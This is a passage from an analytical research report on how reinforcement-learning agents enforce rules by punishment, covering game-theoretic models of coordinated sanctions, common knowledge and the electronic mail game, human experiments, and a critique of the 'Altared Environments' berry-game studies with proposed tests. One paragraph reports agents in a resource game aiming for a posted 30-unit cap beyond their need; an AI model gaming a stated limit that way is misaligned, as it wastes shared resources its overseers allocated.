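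The standard definition also applies the test separately to each recommendation an agent might receive, so when everyone sees the same ruling, the agents must be in an ordinary equilibrium of the sanction game after each possible ruling. A public ruling can select among the equilibria that the game already has, but it can't make punishing worthwhile if the payoffs don't. The formal account specifies what the incentives must be but doesn't explain where they come from. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look closely at the incentives behind enforcement, and their experiments concern how a newcomer recognises the authority that a group follows.

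### Nine punishers

In an example made up for this report, nine agents can punish a violator, and punishment works only if at least six take part. An agent that joins gets +1 if the punishment works and −2 if it doesn't. An agent that stays out gets 0.

An agent thinking of joining needs at least five of the other eight to join as well. If each of them joins independently with probability 0.5, the chance of this is 93/256, or about 0.36. The agent's expected payoff is

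0.36 × 1 − 0.64 × 2 ≈ −0.91

so it should stay out. The others can make the same calculation, and nobody punishes, even though all nine would come out ahead if they acted together.

Now suppose that a public ruling declares the act punishable and that each of the others follows such rulings with probability 0.95. The chance that at least five of them join rises to 0.9996, and the agent can expect a payoff of almost exactly +1. The ruling changes only what the agent can expect of the others, not the payoffs. Joining is worthwhile once each of the others joins with a probability above about 0.63, so they don't have to follow the ruling every time. The 0.95 is an assumption, though, and an agent needs some reason to believe it. Whether it has one depends on what the others believe about one another.

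The example also assumes that only agents that join receive the +1. Suppose instead that joining always subtracts 2 from an agent's payoff and that successful punishment adds 3, which leaves the same net payoffs of +1 and −2 for those that join. If the benefit is a better-behaved community, agents that stay out receive it too. When each of the other eight follows the ruling with probability 0.95, an agent that stays out can expect about 2.98, while one that joins can expect about 1.00. Joining raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point, which is worth far less than the 2 the agent loses, so every agent has a reason to stay out and second-order free-riding returns.

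Hadfield and Weingast avoid this problem by having the boycott fail if either buyer stays out, so neither can leave the work to the other. They accept that the model therefore doesn't address free-riding in larger groups. They conjecture that an agent that shirks would still be worse off, because others would become less confident in the institution, and that this could be enough where only a few agents are in a position to punish each violation. The nine-agent example suggests that making every agent indispensable is a fragile solution. If punishment needed all nine agents, free-riding would be impossible, but the chance that the other eight all join would be only 0.66. Even with a shared benefit of 3, an agent that joined would roughly break even.

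Private rewards may not fully solve the problem either. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite earlier theoretical work in which punishment spreads at first if punishers gain more from it than they lose, but can't become more than modestly common.

Experiments with people give some support to the claim that agreement makes punishment more effective. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, cites nine studies for the finding that punishment promotes cooperation better when it requires a consensus. This evidence for the theory is indirect, because reaching a consensus is different from following a ruling and may also make the punishment seem more legitimate to its target.

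### Harmful rules

The nine-agent calculation does not depend on the content of the ruling, and would come out the same if the authority told the agents to punish whoever plants the most productive berries. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, made the general point in a 1992 paper whose title states that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) explains that group members in Boyd and Richerson's model punish both free-riders and cooperators who fail to punish. Anyone who breaks the rule or declines to enforce it is therefore worse off, whatever the rule is.

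*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* disputes how much follows from this, arguing that real people may not punish non-punishers. But peer punishment can support a harmful norm in practice. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, had people play a game in which contributing to a common pot lost money for both the contributor and the group. Players contributed more when they could punish one another. In a second experiment, most participants considered it socially inappropriate not to contribute, even though that was the efficient choice. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, found that wasteful contributions also increased when players could reward each other. Neither study tests whether an authority makes groups more or less likely to enforce harmful norms.

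Hadfield and Weingast's theory offers a possible reply. Their buyers don't punish non-punishers, and they support R only while it serves them. An authority that relies on its members to punish must therefore offer rules that they find worth enforcing, and must be open and predictable enough for them to judge whether it does. Econlib, an economics website, summarises a later paper in which Hadfield and Weingast argue that the rule of law is stable only because private individuals do much of the enforcing. On this view, the features of a legal order limit what an authority can do without losing its members' support.

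The reply has some force, since it excludes any rule that leaves every punisher worse off than no enforcement would. But it protects only members whose help is needed for enforcement. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if the elite can punish effectively without the peasants, the model allows a rule that ignores wrongs done to peasants. In the nine-agent example, six agents could enforce a rule that harms the other three.

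The limit is also loose. In the buyer example, an institution could miss up to two thirds of the wrongs done to a buyer and still keep that buyer's support. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the required *r* falls to about 0.03. A patient member may therefore keep enforcing very poor rules if the alternative is no rules at all.

The model is also of little use for studying rules against harmless acts, because the institution only hears complaints from buyers that consider themselves wronged. By assumption, any act that a buyer judges wrongful destroys V to save the smaller amount *c*, so deterring it increases the total. The model therefore can't show that an authority would screen out rules that harm the group as a whole.

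Reinforcement learners face a further difficulty. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers compare a future with R to one without it, but a learner discovers what earns reward by varying its own behaviour while the others carry on as before. An agent in a group that enforces blue berries can learn that it gets zapped if it alone plants red, but it can't find out by itself what would happen if everyone switched to red. The agents in *Altared Environments* also don't need to benefit from a rule to enforce it. They are rewarded for zapping the right targets, and that reward would work equally well for any colour the designers chose.

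## Why the ruling has to be common knowledge

In the nine-punisher example, agents follow the ruling only if they are confident enough that the others will too, so both confidence and doubt are self-fulfilling.

An authority's standing is a self-fulfilling belief, in that each agent defers to a council because it expects the others to defer. No agent has a reason to switch to a rival council with better rules while everyone else follows the first. An agent's opinion of the council's merits matters less than what it expects the others to do, and their actions depend on their own expectations in turn. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions this way in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that, in his account, people follow a convention because it is common knowledge among them that they all prefer to follow it. The analysis applies to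 an authority only where agents gain by joining a punishment that others join, so it does not cover the free-riding version of the example.

### Knowing a ruling and knowing that others know it

Suppose a council rules that planting green is punishable. The ruling is common knowledge when every agent knows it, every agent knows that every agent knows it, and so on without end. Telling each agent privately guarantees only the first of these conditions, but telling them all together can make the rest hold as well.

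An announcement can change behaviour even if everyone already knew its content. In a standard puzzle, two of three diners have sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face but her own. All three know that somebody is messy. The cook announces this and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen no sauce and would have wiped her face at once. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Without the announcement this reasoning can't start, because neither messy diner knows that the other knows somebody is messy.

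Lewis argued that agents can have common knowledge without working through an infinite series, which no finite mind can do. A public event makes a proposition E common knowledge if each agent knows that the event happened, can tell from it that everyone knows it happened, and can infer E from it, and if the agents know that they reason alike. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because what people share in this way might not be true.

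The game theorist Robert Aumann gave an equivalent test in 1976. Two possible situations are linked if some agent can't tell them apart. E is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation that a chain of links can reach from the actual one. If any such chain leads to a situation in which the council never ruled, the ruling is not common knowledge.

### A ruling that travels by message

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* how much such a chain can matter. In his game, two players want to coordinate, but only one learns which action would benefit them. The version here adapts the game to punishment and uses numbers close to those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

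Agents X and Y see an act that a council condemns in 49 per cent of cases. If both zap a condemned act, each gets 2 points. An agent loses 4 points if it zaps alone or zaps an act that the council hasn't condemned. Not zapping earns 0. An agent should therefore zap only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to zap too.

Only X hears the council. When the council condemns the act, X's system automatically sends Y a message, Y's system confirms it, X's system confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops, on average after nine messages have arrived.

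A sender that hears nothing back can't tell whether its own message failed (probability 0.1) or the reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that its own message failed is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 1 / (2 − 0.1) ≈ 0.53

This is enough to prevent punishment altogether:

1. Y receives no message. There is only a 9 per cent chance that the council condemned the act, so Y holds fire.
2. X hears the ruling but receives no confirmation. With probability 0.53, Y received nothing and holds fire. The chance that Y zaps is at most 0.47, so X holds fire.
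3. Y receives the message but no reply to its confirmation. With probability 0.53, the confirmation failed, so X is in the position described in step 2 and holds fire. Y therefore holds fire too.
4. X receives one confirmation and then nothing. With probability 0.53, Y is in the position described in step 3, so X holds fire.

The same argument holds for any number of messages, so even after seventeen successful messages, both agents still act as if the council had said nothing. By Aumann's test, the ruling never becomes common knowledge, because a chain of situations, each of which X or Y can't tell apart from the next, always leads back to one with no ruling.

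More reliable messages don't solve the problem. Even if only one message in a thousand failed, a sender that heard nothing back would put the chance that its own message had failed at just over one half. The payoffs matter more. If a lone punisher lost 1 point instead of 4, an agent would need only a one-in-three chance that the other would zap to justify zapping too, and X could reasonably zap at step 2. The problem arises when punishing alone is dangerous.

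The argument also assumes that both agents calculate, and that each is certain the other does. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that this assumption is generally false of real people and that coordination becomes possible without it. Suppose Y thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that X zaps out of habit whenever it hears a ruling. At step 3, the probability that X zaps can then reach 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.4 = 0.68, which is just enough for Y to zap. Calculating agents may therefore be able to follow rulings safely if a few other agents follow them unthinkingly, or are merely suspected of doing so.

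### Belief that is common enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with belief of probability at least *p*. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, every agent believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. A ruling is common *p*-belief if some *p*-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, every agent believes with probability at least *p* that the ruling was made.

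Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, derive how large *p* must be for a risky joint action between two players:

p* = (c − b) / (a − b)

where *a* is the payoff when both act, *b* the payoff of acting alone and *c* the payoff of playing safe. For X and Y this is (0 + 4) / (2 + 4), or two thirds. Under conditions that the example meets, it is an equilibrium for each agent to act only when it believes, with probability at least p*, that there is common p*-belief in the ruling.

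The table applies this to different ways of informing X and Y, with a 10 per cent failure rate in the first three rows.

| How the ruling reaches the agents | Highest *p* for which the ruling can be common *p*-belief | Can they punish together? |
|---|---|---|
| X hears it and sends Y one message, with no replies | 0.90 | Yes |
| X hears it, and both systems keep confirming | 0.47 | No |
| The council sends a separate copy to each agent | 0.90 | Yes |
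| Both agents always hear it | 1 | Yes |

The confirmations prevent coordination, because an agent who waits for one and doesn't receive it has reason to doubt that the other will zap. Without confirmations, X knows that Y has probably received the message, and Y knows that X has heard the ruling, so both can zap. Monderer and Samet likewise showed that the players in Rubinstein's game can coordinate if they have no way to reply.

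Sending each agent its own copy also removes the asymmetry between an agent that knows and one that relies on that agent for news. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) analyses a version in which a mediator informs both players. They can coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding action if the message failure rate is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. For X and Y, that limit is one in three if copies fail independently. Larger groups can tolerate more failures, because a punishment may not need everyone. If each of the nine punishers misses an announcement one time in ten and otherwise follows it, an agent that hears it has a 0.995 probability of being joined by enough of the others.

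Informing a group in parts is less dependable than informing everyone together. *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on the game, found that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A model by the political scientist Michael Chwe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows why it matters who learns what together. Four agents will each join a revolt if at least three take part, and each knows only whether its direct contacts are willing. Suppose all four are willing and their contacts form a square. Each agent knows that it and its two neighbours are willing, which is enough for a revolt. But it doesn't know whether the agent opposite is willing, and if that agent weren't, the neighbours would know of too few willing participants to act, so nobody joins. If the same number of links instead joins three of the agents in a triangle,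 with the fourth attached to one corner, those three have common knowledge that they are willing, and they revolt.

The same reasoning applies to agents deciding whether to punish. A small group whose members all know about one another may manage without an announcement if the punishment needs only a few participants, but such groups are too small for a punishment that needs many. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) argues that public ceremonies help with larger punishments because everyone present can see that everyone else is watching.

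### How people treat shared knowledge

People don't seem to behave like the players in Rubinstein's analysis. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, had 802 people play a game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each sees only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting in the canteen. They do slightly worse if both choose the office, and far worse if they make different choices or go to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

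The 680 online participants started with $10 and played up to ten rounds. A player who claimed the highest certainty about the other's choice lost 1 cent when the two players met in the canteen, 2 cents when both chose the office, and $9.21 when they made different choices. Players who claimed less certainty lost less when they were wrong.

Someone who arrives at 9:00 must choose the office. The canteen is risky for someone who arrives at 8:50, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. It is also risky at 8:40, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and face that risk, and the same reasoning continues back to 8:10. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds a level of shared knowledge. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, and someone who arrives at 8:30 also knows that both know it, but no arrival time makes it common knowledge. Always choosing the office is the only strategy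 that, if both follow it, never leads to different choices.

Participants who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen about 90 per cent of the time, and those who arrived at 8:50 went about half the time. When one member of a pair arrived at 8:50, the two made different choices almost half the time. Two players who always chose the office and claimed the highest certainty would each have kept $9.80. The online participants kept $2.36 on average, and only 14 per cent of pairs finished ten rounds with money left. Students taking a course on multi-agent systems, who played for imaginary money, lost about half as much per round, but they didn't switch to always choosing the office either.

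After the game, Bolander and colleagues asked the players what time it would be safe to go to the canteen if they could agree on a time beforehand. Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there is no such time. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it was common knowledge that both players were in time. Some may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, so the answers about a safe time are better evidence of a mistake.

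Still, going to the canteen early was not necessarily a bad choice, because nearly everyone else who arrived early went there. A player who chose the office at 8:20 would usually have ended up alone. The participants' mistake was thinking the canteen was safe. People may therefore be able to follow an authority with quite shallow shared knowledge, and failures may be concentrated among those who can't tell whether a ruling has reached the others.

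Bolander and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made different choices after public announcements than after private messages. Krafft and colleagues found that a model based on common *p*-belief explained choices in one such set of experiments better than three alternatives.

### Learners without beliefs about beliefs

The reinforcement learners in the berry game don't reason about what others know, and each in effect treats the other agents as part of the environment. Lewis would not count their coordination as a convention, because he excludes even people who coordinate by each taking the other for an automaton that will do its part. For norm enforcement, however, it matters only whether the learners end up punishing the same acts.

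Learning theory gives some grounds for optimism. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1997), and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2000), proved that agents can learn their way to correlated equilibria without common knowledge. Their results use a measure of regret. For two actions *x* and *y*, an agent's regret after T rounds is

R(x, y) = (1/T) Σ [u(y, others' actions) − u(x, others' actions)]

where *u* is the agent's payoff and the sum covers the rounds in which it played *x*. This is how much more it would have earned per round by playing *y* on those occasions. If no agent has positive regret in the long run for any pair of actions, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The agents need no information about one another's payoffs or beliefs. If they also observe a public ruling, and have no regret about what they did after each kind of ruling, the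 same holds for their behaviour after each ruling.

But the set of correlated equilibria includes those in which everyone ignores the authority. Suppose the nine punishers start untrained and join at random half the time. As the earlier calculation showed, an agent then loses 0.91 points on average by joining, so the punishers learn to stay out, even if they all hear every ruling. A reliable public signal makes agreement possible, but whether learners reach it depends on how they behave at the start. The authority's standing is still self-fulfilling, but it now depends on each agent's past rewards instead of its expectations. The theorems also apply to a fixed game that agents repeat many times, and there is no such guarantee for neural networks learning in a Markov game.

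Learners could reproduce the failure in the electronic mail game without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Suppose X and Y begin by zapping whenever they have a ruling or a message. When X receives no confirmation, zapping loses it 1.16 points on average, so it learns not to zap then. This makes zapping unprofitable for Y at step 3, so Y learns not to zap there, and so on. If the agents' observations left out the confirmations, X couldn't tell the unconfirmed cases apart from the rest, and it would gain 1.4 points on average by zapping after every ruling. This is a prediction from the payoffs, not an experimental result, but it suggests that extra information about who has received a ruling could make learners worse at enforcing it.

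*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to build common knowledge into the agents themselves. Agents near one another can often work out which parts of the scene they both see. Each agent feeds this shared information into the same joint policy, using the same random numbers, so they arrive at the same joint plan without communicating. When a group shares too little information, the method can leave the decision to smaller groups or to individual agents. It improved coordination in a simple matrix game and in combat scenarios from the video game *StarCraft II*. However, the agents were fully cooperative and trained together, so unlike agents in the berry game, they had no reason to depart from the plan.

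Other work uses the term more loosely. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, trained groups of five agents on a river-cleaning game much like the one that Vinitsky and colleagues used. They say that their model assumes common knowledge of a norm that everyone should spend time cleaning. In practice, every agent receives a list of how much each player has recently cleaned, and an extra reward term based on it:

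r = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here *c* is the agent's own contribution and c̄ is the group average. With α at about 2.7 and β at about 0.18, an agent that falls 4 units below the average loses about 10.8, while one that exceeds it by 4 loses about 0.72. No agent represents what another knows. The norm is common in that the researchers gave every agent the same measure of good conduct and the same kind of motive to keep up with the others.

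Agents cleaned much more when they could identify one another than in an anonymous condition that corrupted the list. Human groups showed the same difference. Because the model computes the extra reward from the list, the comparison doesn't show whether the anonymous agents lacked information, motivation or both. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the norm is a limitation and suggest that future agents might develop norms through sanctions, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do.

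They also propose predicting that learners will settle on the equilibrium that is easiest to learn, much as people trying to meet go to an obvious place. Both humans and agents took turns cleaning the river instead of dividing it into territories, possibly because random exploration rarely keeps players in separate areas long enough to discover the benefit of doing so. By the same reasoning, learners might follow an authority more readily if its rulings always appeared in the same conspicuous place, because they could more easily connect a ruling with the rewards for acting on it.

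### How public a ruling has to be

An authority can work without strict common knowledge of its rulings. X and Y can punish together after a single unconfirmed message, and people coordinate with much less than common knowledge. But correlation between what agents observe is not enough alone. In the electronic mail game, the numbers of messages that X and Y have received never differ by more than one, yet neither can safely act on the messages.

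The ruling has to be common *p*-belief rather than strict common knowledge, where *p* depends on how much a lone punisher stands to lose. This condition also applies to learners, because the beliefs in its definition are probabilities given what an agent observes. A learner doesn't have to represent these probabilities, since it experiences them as frequencies. A designer can measure the relevant frequency, which is how often the others have also received a ruling when one agent acts on it. Where one punisher is enough, common *p*-belief is unnecessary, and the authority could privately assign each case to a single agent.

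If agents saw a posted rule only when they passed it, knowledge of the rule would spread gradually. In the nine-punisher example, even if every agent that reads the rule obeys it, an agent that has read it should join a punishment only once each of the others is more than 63 per cent likely to have read it too.

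## An experiment with a visible source of rules

*Altared Environments* puts a posted rule of this kind into the berry game. Rakshit Trivedi, Gillian Hadfield and five colleagues presented it as a poster at a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It is the most direct test so far of whether reinforcement learners enforce a rule better when they can see where it comes from.

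An altar in the centre of the map, three squares by three, shows the rule by displaying the approved berry colour. The name alludes to the idea that humans developed sacred places as authoritative sources of rules.

### Three versions of the berry field

Sixteen agents learn independently by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Each episode lasts 2,000 steps. Eight agents prefer red berries and the other eight prefer green. As in the standard game, an agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn white after eating.

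In the altar condition, each agent also has a memory slot that starts empty. When the agent steps onto the altar, the slot fills with an image of the altar's display, which is always red in this experiment. Agents don't know at first that the altar is related to punishment. They can learn this only from the rewards for zapping, which the table lists for the three conditions. The target loses 10 points in every case.

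| Condition | Can agents see the rule? | Zapper's reward if the target is red | Zapper's reward if the target is green, blue or white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | There is no rule | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | No | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | Yes, by visiting the altar | −10 | +10 |

The +10 is a net amount: the punisher loses 10 points for zapping anyone, and the environment gives it 20 if the target was a violator. The scheme follows the taboo experiment by Köster and colleagues, in which the reward function also contained the rule. Since the last two conditions have the same rewards, any difference between them should come from the altar.

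The researchers expected agents to learn first to connect the altar's colour with the rewards for zapping, then to punish the right targets, and finally to plant red to avoid punishment.

### What a zap is worth

If *p* is the probability that the target is a violator, the punisher's expected reward is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

so zapping pays once *p* exceeds one half. An agent can reach that threshold without knowing the rule. If a third of the targets are red, a third green and a third blue, a random zap is correct two times in three and earns 3.3 points on average. White targets improve the odds further. Indiscriminate zapping stops paying only when most agents have turned red. If nine targets in ten are red, each random zap loses 8 points on average. Agents therefore need to tell violators apart most when the group has largely begun to comply.

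These sums are large compared with a berry, which is worth 1 or 2 points. Under the standard ripening rule, a perfect red field would earn a red-preferring agent about 151 points in an episode and a green-preferring agent about 76. The red-preferring agent would earn as much from fifteen correct zaps as from its whole harvest, and the green-preferring agent would need only eight. A green-preferring agent also gets the full reward for zapping others that plant green. The conflict over colours, which made it hard for punishers to agree in the original game, therefore hardly affects the incentive to punish here.

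Violators also have a strong reason to comply. An agent that stops to plant loses a step of eating, which is worth less than a tenth of a point on average, even in a red monoculture. Being zapped carries a fine of 10 points, so planting red is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a zap by as little as one percentage point. Once some agents punish reliably, the free-rider problem should be easy to solve.

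### What the agents did

Groups with the altar earned more than groups with the hidden rule throughout training, and both did better than groups with free sanctioning, which never settled on a colour. The reward curves include berries eaten and points lost by being zapped, but not what punishers gained or lost by zapping.

Leaving out the 20-point payment makes sense, because otherwise a group could seem prosperous merely by zapping a lot. But the curves also omit the 10 points that the punisher loses with each zap. If a group made 100 correct zaps in an episode, the curve would include the 1,000 points that the targets lost but not the 1,000 that the punishers lost. Late in training, groups with the altar punished more than groups with the hidden rule, so the omission makes the altar groups look better by comparison. It isn't clear how much of their advantage would remain if the curves included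 the punishers' losses.

Trained groups in both rule conditions had turned more than 95 per cent of the field into one colour by the middle of an episode. With the standard ripening formula, a field that is 95 per cent red produces about 90 per cent of what an all-red field would, so the altar could have added at most a tenth of the possible yield at that point. It seems to have had more effect on how fast the groups learned. In maps made after 50, 100, 200 and 400 rounds of training, the field is closer to a monoculture with the altar each time. By round 400, most agents in the altar condition had stopped both free-riding and planting other colours, while several in the hidden-rule condition still did one or the other.

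The biggest difference was in punishment. Incorrect zaps became rarer in both conditions. Agents with the altar made more and more correct zaps, whereas agents with the hidden rule eventually almost stopped punishing. *Altared Environments* treats this as important because agents may go back to free-riding once they have a monoculture, and others then have to punish them.

Yet the pattern is odd, because free-riders remained in the hidden-rule groups and zapping one earned 10 points. Perhaps those agents never learned to tell violators from compliant agents reliably, and gave up zapping when random zaps began to lose points. The rise with the altar also needs explaining, because a group with fewer violators offers fewer chances to punish. Agents may have become good at zapping others just after a meal, when even a hard-working planter may be white. That would raise the count of correct zaps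 without preventing much free-riding. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could report how often an agent fires when a violator is in range, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, instead of the number of zaps.

The researchers don't say how many groups they trained in each condition, and they mention no random seeds, error bars or statistical tests. Results in this game can vary widely from one group to the next, as they did for Vinitsky and colleagues. If each curve in the altar experiment comes from a single group, the difference between the curves could be luck. Training used a single graphics processor, so repeating the experiment shouldn't require much hardware.

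### An altar that always shows the same colour

Even a large, well-replicated advantage would not show that the agents treated the altar as an authority. The approved colour was red in every episode, so an agent could learn to zap anyone who wasn't red and then stop looking at the altar. A policy that ignores the memory slot can earn exactly as much from zapping as one that uses it.

This makes the altar's apparent benefit harder to explain. The researchers conjecture that the altar helps agents connect the content of the norm with correct punishment. Its image never varies, but it might still make the relevant pattern easier for a neural network to find. However, the altar is also a landmark in the middle of the map, and the memory slot gives each agent an extra input that changes when the agent visits the altar. Either could affect how agents move or learn, whatever colour the altar displays.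 The experiment had no blank or misleading altar to rule this out.

Later work by three of the same researchers supplies a suitable standard. In a research agenda that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026, Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield and Trivedi define normative competence over a whole distribution of communities with different rules. An agent is competent to within ε if, across that distribution,

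(value achieved by an agent that knows the rules) − (value achieved by this agent) ≤ ε

In the 2024 experiment, the distribution contains a single community, so an agent that has memorised "zap anyone who isn't red" passes the test perfectly. If the approved colour were instead equally likely to be red, green or blue, and the agent met one target of each colour, an agent that reads the altar correctly would zap the two violators and earn 20 points every time. The memoriser would earn 20 when the altar shows red, but otherwise it would zap one compliant agent and one violator and earn nothing. It would average 6.7 points, 13.3 fewer than the agent that reads the altar. Changing the altar's colour would therefore make it possible to tell the two agents apart, which the original experiment could not do.

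The researchers acknowledge that their altar contained fixed information and suggest that later experiments use changing rules and several institutions that agree or conflict. They also predict, but did not test, that agents trained with altars will adapt quickly to new environments.

### Who selected the rule?

In theory, the authority selects one of several possible rules, but in the altar experiment the reward function already sets the rule and the altar displays it. A punisher gains 10 points for zapping a green-planter even if all the other agents are zapping red-planters. It doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do, so the punishers face no coordination problem.

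The payments also make it hard to separate the effect of having a rule from the effect of being paid to follow it, because the hidden-rule condition has both and the free-sanctioning condition has neither. A complete comparison would need a fourth condition, with a visible altar and no payment for punishing violators. That condition would be closest to the institution Hadfield and Weingast describe, which announces what is wrongful but cannot pay the people who act on its rulings.

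The experiment also leaves the claim about common knowledge untested. Each agent stores what it reads from the altar in a private memory, so an agent that knows the rule has no reliable way to tell whether its neighbours know it. That uncertainty made punishment risky in the previous section's examples, but it makes no difference here, because an agent can punish alone and collect its reward. Replacing the private memory with a public announcement would not change the incentive to zap.

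Making a rule visible can affect behaviour in other ways too. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity. A mechanism limits every request to 30 units in both conditions, but only one condition tells the agents the limit. The study tracks "cap-seeking", in which agents that need fewer than 30 units aim for the limit instead of requesting what they need. It concludes that an institution can influence behaviour through information as well as enforcement. It also suggests that posting a limit risks leading agents to treat it as a target. No agent punishes another in this game, so it does not test coordination among punishers.

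### An altar that changes

A follow-up experiment uses a different game to address the problem of the constant colour. Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues (2024) presented the results in *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Seven agents collect apples from six patches, grouped into a red, a blue and a green zone. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch that is picked bare never grows back.

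The rule permits harvesting in at most one of the three zones at any time. The environment picks the zone at random, with probability proportional to the number of apples in it. When the number of apples in the permitted zone falls below a threshold, the environment picks again and the altar changes colour. If all the zones are depleted enough, the altar shows a yellow fire to signal that nobody may harvest for a while.

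A zap removes its target for 25 steps. The punisher loses 10 points for each zap and gains 20 if the target was harvesting in a forbidden zone, so the net rewards match those in the berry experiment. The comparison condition again used a hidden rule with the same classification and rewards. Hadfield and colleagues report significantly higher collective returns and less depletion with the altar, as well as more correct sanctions and fewer incorrect ones. Agents also learned to visit the altar regularly.

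These visits are better evidence that agents use what the altar shows than anything in the 2024 workshop paper. Visiting takes time away from picking apples, and agents can't just memorise the permitted colour because it changes. The increase in correct sanctions also suggests that agents use the colour when deciding whom to zap. However, the slides don't state the size of the effects in words or how many groups the researchers trained.

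The higher returns are harder to interpret, because the altar also provides information about the apples. It tends to point to the zone with the most apples, and yellow fire means that stocks are low everywhere. An agent could benefit from this information even without any punishment. To find out how much of the improvement comes from enforcement, researchers would need a version with the same altar and no zapping, or one in which the permitted zone is unrelated to the number of apples.

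The follow-up still rewards punishers for following the altar, and it leaves open whether agents learn a general rule. Hadfield and colleagues ask whether agents can learn to punish what is on the altar rather than a specific behavior, such as eating blue berries. They propose training agents in a game with poisoned berries and then moving them to the apple game with the same kind of altar, but they present this as an open question. *Current Research*, a page on Hadfield's website, describes a similar aim of training agents to look for the institution in any environment, with rewards for sanctioning whatever it forbids.

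No full paper on the changing altar seems to have appeared. Hadfield's June curriculum vitae (2026) lists "The Altar Project" as a work in progress, with Trivedi, Konstantinos Mitsopoulos and Hadfield-Menell as co-authors.

### A better test

A more decisive experiment could keep the berry game and change the approved colour at random between episodes. If the agents follow the altar, their zaps should change with the colour. Researchers could also change the altar's colour halfway through an episode, to see whether the group revises its norm together or splits into agents that have read the new rule and agents that haven't.

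At least one colour should never appear on the altar during training. The game has three berry colours, so researchers could train agents with altars that show red or green and reserve blue for the final test. The agents would see blue berries and blue avatars throughout training, and would learn that planting blue is always punishable. If they spare blue-planters when the altar first turns blue, they must have learned to compare the target with the altar. If they keep zapping blue-planters, they have probably learned one response to a red altar and another to a green one. The altar should use the same shade as the avatars, because otherwise the agents might fail only because they did not recognise the colour.

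The control should be an altar with the same size, location and memory slot as the real one, but with a display unrelated to the rule. If it helps agents as much as the real altar when the rule is fixed, the 2024 result came from the landmark or the extra input. In a related control with language-model agents, Sarkar and colleagues used a chieftain whose announcements the rest of the group didn't follow.

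Removing the payment for punishers is harder to do informatively. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents never learned to punish when it cost them more than it earned, and the same would probably happen here with or without an altar. Researchers could instead lower the payment in steps. If the environment pays *R* for a correct zap that costs 10, punishing is profitable when

p > 10 / R

To gain from punishing, an agent must then be right more than 50 per cent of the time if *R* is 20, and more than 83 per cent if *R* is 12. An altar could keep punishment going at a lower *R* by making agents more accurate. At 10 or below, an agent never gains from punishing, however accurate it is. If groups with an altar kept punishing there while groups without one did not, the altar would be doing more than supplying information. A milder variant would train agents with the reward and then withdraw it, to see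 how long enforcement lasts.

Another option is to reward agents for agreeing with one another. A zap might earn a reward only if most other agents have recently zapped targets of the same colour. This is still a subsidy, but it doesn't favour the colour on the altar, so the group could settle on any rule. Researchers would give each group an altar with a randomly chosen colour and check whether the group's norm matched it. With three colours, groups that ignored the altar but settled on one approved colour would match it a third of the time by chance. Among 20 such groups, 12 or more would match only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

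Under this payment scheme, an agent's reward depends on what the others know, so the experiment could also test whether making the altar's colour public affects punishment. Some groups would see the colour together at the start of each episode, while in others each agent would have to find the altar alone. For a fair comparison, researchers would count only zaps by agents that had already seen the colour. If agents that saw it together were readier to punish, the difference would come from what they could expect of one another.

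## How a newcomer learns which authority a group obeys

The agents in the altar experiments had only one altar to consult, and the environment rewarded them for enforcing whatever rule the altar displayed. A newcomer to an established group may find several authorities announcing rules, including some that nobody obeys. If it follows one of those authorities, it will break the group's actual rules and may punish members for obeying them.

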